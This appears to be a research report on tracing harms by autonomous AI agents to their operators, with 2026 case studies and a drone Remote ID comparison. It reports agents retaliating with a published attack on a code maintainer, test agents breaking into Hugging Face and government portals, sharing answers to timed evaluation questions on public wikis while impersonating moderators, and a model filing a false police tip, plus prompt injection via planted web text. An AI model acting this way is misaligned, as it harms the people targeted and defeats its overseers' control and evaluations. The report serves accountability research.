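# Attributing harms from autonomous AI agents when the operator is unknown

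## What it takes to trace an agent's action to a person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, browsing or running code, with little human direction. Most agents consist of a large language model and ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding calls the model repeatedly, carries out the action specified in each output and feeds the result into the next call. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its task and accounts. Attribution means identifying the operator whose agent took an observed action, to a stated standard of proof. When an agent harasses someone or overloads a website, the people affected can see what it did but often cannot tell who operates it.

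Researchers define "AI agent" differently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on method. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets a firm cut-off with four conditions. A product must do most of a task on its own, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls without help), change things in its environment as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across different kinds of task. A script that posts the same message every hour fails most of these conditions, though someone who receives the messages may not be able to tell it from an agent.

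### Who stands behind an agent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that monitors prices and, because of a configuration mistake, sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. If a shopkeeper set it up, the shopkeeper is the operator, and any staff who type requests into it are users. The company that trained the model is the model developer. The model provider hosts the model and records each call against a customer account. Developer and provider are often the same company, but firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also serve open models to paying customers. A hosting company rents out the server that runs the scaffolding. The platform is the website, mail service or programming interface on which the agent acts, and in this example it is also the victim.

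In commercial products, one company may fill several of these roles, or several parties may share one. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see the other's contribution. An investigator starting from OpenAI's records would presumably reach HubSpot first, and would then need HubSpot's records to identify the customer.

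Companies and legislators also use the word "operator" for parties other than the one meant here. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines operators in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) as companies and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. Users are the people who then interact with it. A shopkeeper who writes an agent's scaffolding is an operator in both senses. If the shopkeeper subscribes to a finished agent from a software company, Anthropic's "operator" is the software company, and the person who chose the task is a user. The EU's AI Act uses the term more broadly, covering everyone from the provider to the importer and the distributor, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* text of the definitions. The Act's closer equivalent to "operator" as used here is "deployer", a person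 or body using an AI system under its own authority, but that definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. It may therefore exclude someone who runs a harassing agent from home as a private project.

### Four questions

Tracing the price-monitoring agent to a person means finding out whether it was an agent at all, which instance it was, which account it ran on, and who controlled that account.

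A flood of requests could come from an AI agent, an ordinary script, or a crowd of people, and voluntary disclosure rarely shows which. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products they surveyed tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven products publish stable technical markers that websites can use to check their traffic, and six use browser labels like Chrome's, which make their visits look like a person's.

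A popular agent product has a great many instances, or running copies, so recognising the product does not identify which one acted. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same system can have different tools and instructions, so one may do harm while the rest behave as intended. An agent can also start other agents to handle parts of its task, and when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, there were no methods for determining when an agent had done so.

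The instance usually depends on more than one account, such as one with the model provider, another with the hosting company and perhaps a third with a mail service. Any of these may be registered under a false name, or under the real name of someone who wasn't running the agent. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay on computer intrusions that predates the present generation of agents, gives the example of a car that has killed a pedestrian, where knowing who owns the car does not establish who was driving. Similarly, a thief can use someone else's account with stolen login details. Agents can also keep running after their owner dies, and owners can hide their control behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.

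An investigator's purpose determines how many of the four answers they need. A model provider can stop the harm by suspending an account without knowing who holds it, but compensation and punishment require identifying a person or a company.

### Finding the operator and assigning blame

Correctly identifying a person does not settle who should answer for the harm. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who started the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible. In the essay's example, a Chinese citizen at a keyboard in Greece breaks into a US Defense Department computer through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. The intruder belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators may be able to find the machines through technical forensics and, with other evidence, identify who was at the keyboard.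 Whether to blame the crime group, Russia, China or Greece is a legal and political judgement. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for cyber operations that AI systems carry out on behalf of states. It treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as independent findings.

With agents, finding the operator is less likely to settle who is responsible, because the operator may not have wanted or foreseen the harmful act. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. A perfect trace would lead to the operator's account, even though the proximate cause is the stranger who planted the instruction. In the case studies of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people tended to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party even though others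 could steer the agent into acting against the owner's interests. The law article *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that autonomy can shield everyone involved, since it obscures the foreseeability and intent on which liability usually depends. Vicarious liability, for example, fails where the user had no right and ability to supervise what the agent did. Participants in a Washington workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology, and summarised in its *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), saw value in strict liability because it fixes in advance who answers for which part of an agent's life cycle. Such a rule would make the operator's intent matter less, but someone would still have to find the operator.

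### The chain and its arithmetic

From the victim's side, a harmful action leads to a proven operator only if five things happen in turn. Somebody notices the harm (N). Somebody recognises an agent as its source (R). Investigators link the agent instance to an account (A), and then the account to a person or organisation (I). Finally a court, a regulator or a company's abuse team accepts the proof (C). The probability that the whole chain holds is

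$$P = P(N)\cdot P(R\mid N)\cdot P(A\mid N,R)\cdot P(I\mid N,R,A)\cdot P(C\mid N,R,A,I)$$

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

Take some purely illustrative values, which are not measurements of anything: 0.8 for noticing, 0.7 for recognising an agent, 0.5 for finding the account, 0.8 for naming the person and 0.7 for proof. Then

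$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.16$$

Every step works at least half the time, and still only about one harmful action in six ends with a proven operator.

If better monitoring caught every harm, the first factor would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the total from 0.16 to 0.20. Making the account link certain instead would roughly double the total, to 0.31. In general, making a link certain divides the total by that link's old value, so the weakest link offers the largest possible gain. If an operator hides well enough to cut the chance of finding the account to 0.05, the total drops to about 0.016. Perfecting all four of the other links would then raise it only to 0.05, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor.

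Ordinary cybercrime gives some idea of how few cases can end in a result, even when each step has a working method. An older estimate in *Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, is that about 3 in 1,000 malicious cyber incidents in the United States each year lead to an arrest. The volume has grown since then. According to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*, the FBI's report for 2025 counted more than a million cybercrime complaints for the first time, with reported losses of $20.87 billion. An arrest rate understates attribution, because police may know who committed a crime but be unable to reach them.

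The formula leaves out shortcuts and false accusations. An operator may admit responsibility, or a provider may find the misuse in its own records, as OpenAI did in the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, where it separately noticed anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. P measures how often investigators identify the right operator, but not how often they name an innocent one, and a procedure that raises P can also lead to more false accusations.

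### Why no one party can see the whole

The account link deserves its low number in the example because of where the evidence sits. Chocron and colleagues call the problem the observability gap. Agents, they stress, are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same networks and services and leave much the same traces. But the traces end up with different parties:

| Party | What it typically holds | What it typically lacks |
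|---|---|---|
| Victim or platform | The harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic | The identity of the model provider, the session and the customer account |
| Model provider | The content and time of each model call, the session and the customer account | The agent's actions in the outside world |
| Hosting company | The renter's billing details and the server's connections | The task the agent was pursuing |
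| Operator | The instructions, the tools and the accounts | In careless cases, any awareness of the harm |

The company flooded with price queries does not know which provider to ask. Even if it guessed correctly, that provider would have to find one session among a very large number running at the same time, and the complaint would contain nothing the provider could search for. The canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose would supply a search term by placing distinctive content where the agent will read it.

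Investigators can already trace an agent's action to a person by hand, using platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this is sufficient for individual incidents but object that it doesn't scale, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. As a warning, they cite the US catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. This analogy comes from a neighbouring field and doesn't show how many agent incidents there will be. The concern is still plausible, because one operator can run many agents at once and the work of tracing each agent does not fall in proportion.

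Almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a few developers are well placed to keep a large share of the relevant records. But an operator who runs a downloaded model on a private machine creates no provider record. Chocron and colleagues leave that case outside their scope and expect even malicious operators to favour hosted models, which are easier to use and more capable. That preference becomes less likely as downloadable models improve. Even a hosted agent may leave incomplete records, because a company running an agent for others may choose not to store the agent's inputs, as Chan and colleagues note, out of respect for users' privacy.

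### Cooperative, careless and evasive operators

The strength of each link depends heavily on the operator. Cooperative operators identify themselves, for instance by attaching a readable label to their agent. Careless operators don't identify themselves, but they don't hide either. The shopkeeper, for example, used a real name and a company credit card and never thought about being found. Evasive operators try to stay hidden by using false names, stolen accounts or software that strips telltale content before it reaches the model provider.

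This division differs from the one between innocent and malicious operators. Chocron and colleagues sort operators by whether they want the harm. *Drone Incident Management at Aerodromes* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), does the same in finer steps for people who fly drones near airports. Its categories run from the "clueless", who do not know the rules, through the careless and the reckless to activists, and then to criminals and terrorists. Intent matters for punishment, but it is an awkward starting point for tracing because, as EASA concedes, establishing intent is even harder than identifying the drone. Intent also predicts behaviour imperfectly. A fraudster may pay with a traceable card, while a law-abiding company may disguise its agent because websites block automated visitors. A single average for P hides these differences. Any measure that relies on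 operators labelling their agents will raise P for cooperative operators, may raise it for careless ones if the label is on by default, and will do little to raise it for evasive ones.

Drones pose a physical version of the same problem. People can see what a drone does, but its operator is elsewhere and no name on it is legible from the ground. States have already tried requiring identification through Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts the drone's identifier, its position and usually the pilot's position. These rules are in force and some operators ignore them, so there is a record to examine. Under the EU's rules for low-risk flights, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, so a search can begin nearby, whereas an agent's operator may be on another continent and may be running hundreds of copies. Drones should be easier to trace in that respect, and if identification fails for them, it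 would need some special advantage to work for agents. The most likely advantage is the model provider's log, which has no obvious counterpart for drones.

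## Agent incidents whose operator was unknown at first

In 2026 AI agents affected several people and organisations that did not know who was operating them. Five of these cases have enough public evidence to trace the harmful act to an operator, or to show where tracing stopped. A private individual ran the agent in one case. OpenAI or Anthropic ran it in the other four while training, testing or using its own models, so the company was the developer, model provider and operator at once.

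### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog. Shambaugh wrote about the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. He had already worked out that the attack's author was an agent running on OpenClaw, a freely available program that people install on their own machines, but he did not know who operated the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack.

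Shambaugh asked his readers for forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, the code-hosting site where it worked. With a fuller set of the same data, Shambaugh found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this period. The timeline is good evidence that software was doing the work, since nobody works at regular intervals for that long. But it can't rule out an order from the operator, because typing an instruction to retaliate would take a few seconds and leave no trace on GitHub.

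The agent's hours of activity did not help locate the operator either. Such hours can hint at a person's time zone, but this agent was often replying to other people, and Shambaugh concluded that his time-of-day plot mostly reflected the habits of American users. The agent's own statements were no more useful. In one comment, it mentioned guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself.

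Shambaugh had nothing left to analyse, so he appealed to the operator directly. He asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and said they could stay anonymous. To prove ownership, they were to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. The test needs no cooperation from GitHub or a model provider, because only someone who controls the account can post the key. It shows that the person controls the account without revealing their name.

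The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and, according to The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator had also switched between several models from several providers, so even a provider that knew exactly what to look for would have found only part of MJ Rathbun's activity in its records. It is unclear whether the operator intended this. Separating an experimental agent from one's private accounts is sensible practice, but it also makes the operator harder to trace.

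There is good evidence that this person controlled the agent. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog and included the operator's copy of the "soul document", a text file that sets the agent's personality. That copy matched one the agent had posted, apart from several missing lines at the end. The statement also contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used plain ones, so it was probably written in a word processor.

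The evidence for what the operator did on the day is much weaker. The operator said that most instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and that none of them ordered the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had written it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. The operator's messages to the agent would show which explanation is correct, but only the operator has them.

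Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic group but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account soon became inactive. The operator's name is still not public.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an intruder had reached part of its production systems, some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had logged more than 17,000 actions from a swarm of short-lived machines, and it recognised the intruder as an autonomous agent system. It could not identify the attacker, and it described the underlying model as "still not known".

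According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was using in internal cybersecurity tests, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had considered a commercial hosted model that someone had jailbroken or a downloadable model with no restrictions, but neither was correct. Asking every model provider to search its customer accounts would not have identified the operator, because no customer was involved.

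The report also describes how OpenAI discovered its own role. On 17 July, the day after the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced the connection publicly on 21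 July.

The matching credentials alone were not conclusive. Some had been exposed on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them, and OpenAI's report says only that the match made a shared incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. An unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to use either. The identification rests on the combined evidence, and each company had only part of it until they shared their findings.

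Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue pointing to OpenAI before OpenAI called. The report does not date that finding, so nobody outside can tell whether Hugging Face would have identified the operator on its own, or how soon. Hugging Face would still have needed OpenAI's records to tell whether the activity came from an OpenAI test or from an outsider who had broken into an OpenAI server.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led its staff to the same family of tests, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop them. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Although the company operated the agents and held all the logs, it did not automatically know what they were doing.

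### The German wiki

The third case involved DSE wiki, a German-language site for software developers that is about 25 years old and had only 20 edits in the previous decade. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki. The agents had used it to swap answers to timed research questions. They first posted successfully on 24 May, and most of the posts came in the week after 16 June.

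A human moderator of the German wiki noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is therefore not quite right to say that nobody noticed until late August. The harm was visible within ten days, but recognising its source took three more months, and happened only because the four researchers had gone looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked a language model to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and then searched those sites.

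Their case that OpenAI ran the agents combines several clues of very unequal value. A clue should count according to how much likelier it would be if OpenAI ran the agents than if somebody else did. Write $O$ for the hypothesis that OpenAI was the operator, $\bar O$ for the alternative and $E$ for the clue. Then

$$\frac{P(O\mid E)}{P(\bar O\mid E)}=\frac{P(O)}{P(\bar O)}\times\frac{P(E\mid O)}{P(E\mid \bar O)}$$

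The last fraction is the factor by which the clue multiplies the odds.

**Self-given names.** The agents signed themselves with handles such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Agents with no reason to hide might well name their real operator, but a prankster or a rival could also have chosen these handles. The researchers found the same agents impersonating the site's moderators, so at least some of the names on these pages were false. Still, a prankster or a rival had no obvious reason to keep up the pretence over thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody read.

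The agents made 98.5% of the edits from internet addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This makes it more likely that OpenAI was responsible, but not 98.5% likely. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, as Reuters notes, but any business or private customer can rent a server there. If, purely for illustration, OpenAI's agents would almost always appear under Azure addresses and an unrelated operator's would do so one time in five, the addresses would multiply the odds that OpenAI was responsible by about five, which is well short of proof. Microsoft could say which customer held each address, but it has no duty to tell a wiki's volunteers. A few of the agents' connections came through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and the anonymising network Tor, which also don't reveal the customer.

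**Fetch traffic.** The researchers plotted visits from OpenAI's systems alongside the agents' edits. These visits show that OpenAI's software loaded the pages, but not on whose behalf. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that visits labelled ChatGPT-User happen because someone asked ChatGPT a question. That person could be any ChatGPT user, including a curious reader who had pasted in a link to the wiki.

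**Visits from OpenAI addresses.** Addresses that the researchers associate with OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited. The visits alone show only that people at OpenAI had heard of the wiki, and they might have been studying someone else's agents. But then it is much harder to explain why the agents stopped a day after the first visit, because an onlooker cannot switch off another operator's agents. The only other explanation is that the task happened to end that week.

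The content of the posts supports the same conclusion. The agents were answering questions in series, usually of five, and had as little as 65 seconds for some questions. This format suits training or testing a model and has little other use, but OpenAI is not the only company that trains models.

Multiplying the factors for all these clues would overstate the total, because the clues are not independent. An impersonator who signed as OpenAI might also rent an Azure server to look convincing, but could not have arranged for OpenAI's staff to turn up the day before the agents fell silent. That sequence provides most of the evidence for the attribution. The researchers were suitably careful, writing that the agents "appear to be" OpenAI's. They also pointed out that the agents' internal reasoning, which would be much better evidence of what happened, is in OpenAI's records.

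According to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were the company's own or when it had learned of them. The spokesperson also complained that the researchers had not let OpenAI review their findings before publication. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed the incident only after Reuters made it public. By then, 103 days had passed since the first post. How long OpenAI had known is still disputed. The visits in the logs suggest that it knew in June, while anonymous sources told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident some weeks before September. Both may be true if the people who looked in June did not tell the officials.

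### Further sites, and what Wikimedia "believes"

Publication set off a volunteer search, which Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, joined within hours. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes new sites turning up continually, and Fortune (2026) counted 12 sites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for one campus news address, which contained one user's access key and queries about FBI crime data.

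According to Reuters, the volunteers mostly looked for strings of data that appeared on both the German wiki and another site at around the same time, for identical or similar usernames, and for activity aimed at the same obscure questions. A long and unusual string is strong evidence that two sites hosted the same group of agents. A username is weaker evidence, since others can copy it, and a shared topic is weaker still. These matches connect sites to each other but don't identify the company behind the agents, so the link to OpenAI is only as strong as it was for the first wiki. If that identification had been wrong, the same error would have applied to every site on the list.

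In some cases the volunteers could also trace the activity to Azure addresses, with the same limits as before. Their counts of the sites differed, and Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number above ten. When a volunteer had neither a match nor a revealing address, they had a trace of an agent but did not know which company to ask about it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, had better evidence than any volunteer because it had its own server logs and a security team to read them. It began an investigation after the September reports and published the results on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that it found unapproved edits to its wikis, some of them potentially malicious; failed attempts to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool that it hosts; and millions of automated requests. The requests may have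 contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate.

Even so, the foundation did not say outright that the agents were OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation attributed each kind of activity to agents it "believes" OpenAI operated, and called one group "likely" OpenAI's. OpenAI did not respond to The Record, the news site Greig was writing for. Retellings soon dropped the foundation's caution, and Greig's own report opens by attributing the activity to "OpenAI agents" without qualification.

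The wording suits the evidence, since a platform's logs can make one operator much more likely than the rest without confirming it. The foundation had also focused its search on agents run by OpenAI. Such a search will find OpenAI's agents if they are there, but it reveals very little about how many other operators' agents visited the same sites.

### The Australian government portals

On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs reached parts of Services Australia's Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. The agency, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, seems not to have noticed, and learned of the access from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email sent to a public inbox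 on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI says that it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident, so neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about it for about the first eight weeks of the 84 days. OpenAI then waited roughly four more weeks to tell Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

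The government was also slow to respond. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts from the period show delays and worries in Canberra. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. That day, Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems. Bot Mutiny's later account puts the total at four.

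Nobody disputes who the operator was, but accounts differ on what the agent did and whether it was a "hack", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) objects to the word because the site was a public statistics portal, built so that anyone could download health data without logging in. OpenAI says its model obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Albanese added that the agent had written files to an internal server. When Novaknown's article appeared, that claim was still under forensic investigation and OpenAI's published account did not support it. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

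The objection that the portal was public carries limited weight, because OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions, which is more than downloading a table. A public site can still have parts that visitors are not supposed to reach. This does not settle whether the access broke Australian law.

An admission like this one almost certainly identifies the operator, since a company has little reason to confess falsely to breaking into a government website. It is weaker evidence of what happened, because the operator chooses which facts to include and has reason to describe the incident mildly. The victim may also start its own investigation three months late, with only the server records it still has.

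### The Philadelphia tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

The police received the tip and marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). As on the German wiki, somebody saw the agent's output and took it for a familiar nuisance, so nobody had a reason to ask where it came from. Anthropic itself reported the connection about two months later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

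Anthropic judged the impact of the incidents to be minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. That judgement seems fair for this one tip, since the spam label kept it from doing much damage. A more plausible tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they could not have known from the tip that a language model had made it up.

### How long it took, and who supplied the answer

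The delays below run from the first known harmful act to the day somebody linked it to an operator. The Hugging Face delay starts on 9 July, when the attack began according to the timeline Fortune (2026) compiled from the company's disclosures. OpenAI dates the compromise of the production systems themselves to 11–13 July.

| Case | First harmful act | Link to an operator | Delay | Who made the link | Main evidence |
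|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Attack post, February | Operator came forward, unnamed | 6 days; no name since | The operator | Control of the agent's blog, matching soul document |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July, public on 21 July | 11 days | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Same credentials, storage account and server name in both investigations |
| DSE wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed afterwards | Visits from OpenAI addresses just before the agents stopped |
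| Australian portals | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's review of its own runs |
| Philadelphia tip | July | About two months later | About 2 months | Anthropic | Anthropic's own investigation |

In three of the five cases, the operator named itself, which settled who was responsible. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator's admission established that they controlled the agent but did not reveal who they are. The German wiki case was the only one in which outsiders found a name first, and OpenAI's confirmation then removed the doubt. No victim, court, police force or hosting company identified the operator from its own evidence alone.

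The delays were shortest in the two cases where the victim recognised that an agent was involved and said so publicly. Shambaugh's posts gave the operator something to respond to, and Hugging Face's notice gave OpenAI an incident to compare with its own. In the other three cases, none of those affected knew that an agent was involved, and the delays lasted months.

We can't estimate how often the chain as a whole succeeds from these five famous cases, since they became famous largely because somebody found out who was behind them. If a thousand agents had done similar harm and ten operators had admitted responsibility, newspapers would have run about ten stories naming the operator and very few about the other cases. The Philadelphia tip would have stayed in a spam folder if Anthropic had not gone back through its records.

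The five incidents were also not discovered independently. OpenAI discovered the Australian access in its review after the Hugging Face attack. The same attack prompted the search that found the German wiki, and reports about the wiki led the volunteers to find further sites and Wikimedia to investigate. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, several of these discoveries might never have happened.

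The operators are unusual as well. Four of the five cases involve large AI companies, which had extensive logs of their agents' activity, staff to search those logs, and reputations that concealing an incident could damage further. The MJ Rathbun operator had less to lose by staying silent and came forward only anonymously. None of the five operators both set out to do harm and was determined not to be found. Such an operator would have no reason to send the email that Services Australia received.

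## How Remote ID links a drone to its pilot

The victims in the five agent cases lacked the evidence to identify the operator on their own. Remote ID is meant to give everyone near a drone that evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, calls it a "digital license plate" in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which contains the rule and the reasons for it.

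A drone's serial number works like a licence plate, because a government register links it to an owner. Unlike a plate, Remote ID usually also broadcasts the pilot's position, so someone nearby can walk over and find the pilot without knowing a name. The position helps only while the drone is flying, but the serial number remains useful afterwards if somebody recorded it.

### Registration and the three ways to comply

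Owners must register nearly all drones with the FAA. The main exception is for drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less that people fly only for recreation, according to *Drones* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The owner supplies a name, contact details and the drone's serial number. Recreational owners may list several drones under one registration.

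Pilots can then comply in three ways, which the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets out under *Operating Requirement*. Most new drones have a built-in transmitter, which manufacturers have had to include since September 2022. The manufacturer declares to the FAA that the model meets the technical requirements. The drone tests its own transmitter and cannot take off unless the transmitter is broadcasting. If the signal fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

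Someone with an older or home-built drone can attach a broadcast module, a small transmitter with its own serial number, and add that number to the registration. The pilot must keep the drone in sight and check before each flight that the module works. The drone can still take off if the module isn't working, so compliance depends on the pilot remembering to check and choosing to obey.

A drone with no Remote ID transmitter may fly only within an FAA-recognised identification area, such as a model-aircraft club's field or a school's grounds. The pilot must also stay inside the area and keep the drone in sight. A missing signal there does not necessarily mean that the flight is illegal.

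The duty on pilots took effect on 16 September 2023. The FAA acknowledged that many would find it difficult or impossible to comply in time, and said it might not penalise violations before 16 March 2024.

### What the drone broadcasts

The required fields differ slightly between built-in transmitters and add-on modules:

| Information | Built-in transmitter | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number |
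| Drone | Position, altitude and velocity | Position, altitude and velocity |
| Pilot | Current position and altitude of the control station | Position and altitude of the take-off point |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

A Remote ID module may have no connection to the pilot's controller, so it reports the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. A pilot who walks away after launch will no longer be at that point.

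Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires both kinds of transmitter to send at least one message per second. The reported horizontal positions must be within 100 feet of the true ones 95% of the time. That is usually accurate enough to find a pilot in an open field, but on a crowded street it may leave dozens of candidates.

The signal uses unlicensed radio frequencies, like Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and an openly published format, so that ordinary phones with a suitable app can receive it. Licensed frequencies could have given better range and reliability, but the FAA rejected them because people would have needed special receivers. The FAA also prohibited encrypting the required fields, so police, other pilots and neighbours can all read them.

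Many drone users objected to broadcasting the pilot's position. Some described threats and assaults, including threats with guns, and feared that thieves would use the signal to find expensive equipment. The FAA kept the position public because it considered this necessary for finding the pilot. It offered people worried about privacy a session ID to use instead of the serial number. The FAA and police could match the session ID to a particular drone, but the public could not.

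The American Civil Liberties Union objected that session IDs would do nothing to stop the government from tracking individuals and would shield companies from public scrutiny. It proposed allowing them for individuals but not commercial operators. The FAA left the method of assigning session IDs to a later policy, and in June 2024 GAO still described them as something pilots might be able to use in the future.

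### Why the FAA dropped internet reporting

The FAA's original proposal, published in December 2019, would also have required drones to report over the internet to private service suppliers, which would have kept the data for six months. An investigator could have searched this data for a drone after it had landed, and the mobile phone network would have greatly reduced the need for local receivers.

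The FAA received about 53,000 comments, many of them hostile. Rural users pointed out that some of the safest places to fly had no mobile coverage. Others objected to paying for data plans and subscriptions, or to private companies keeping records of their flights. An attack on the suppliers' computers might have grounded drones across the country. The FAA also convened a group of prospective suppliers, which identified technical problems the agency admitted it had not foreseen. For example, it was difficult to specify how systems should work together before manufacturers had designed the drones.

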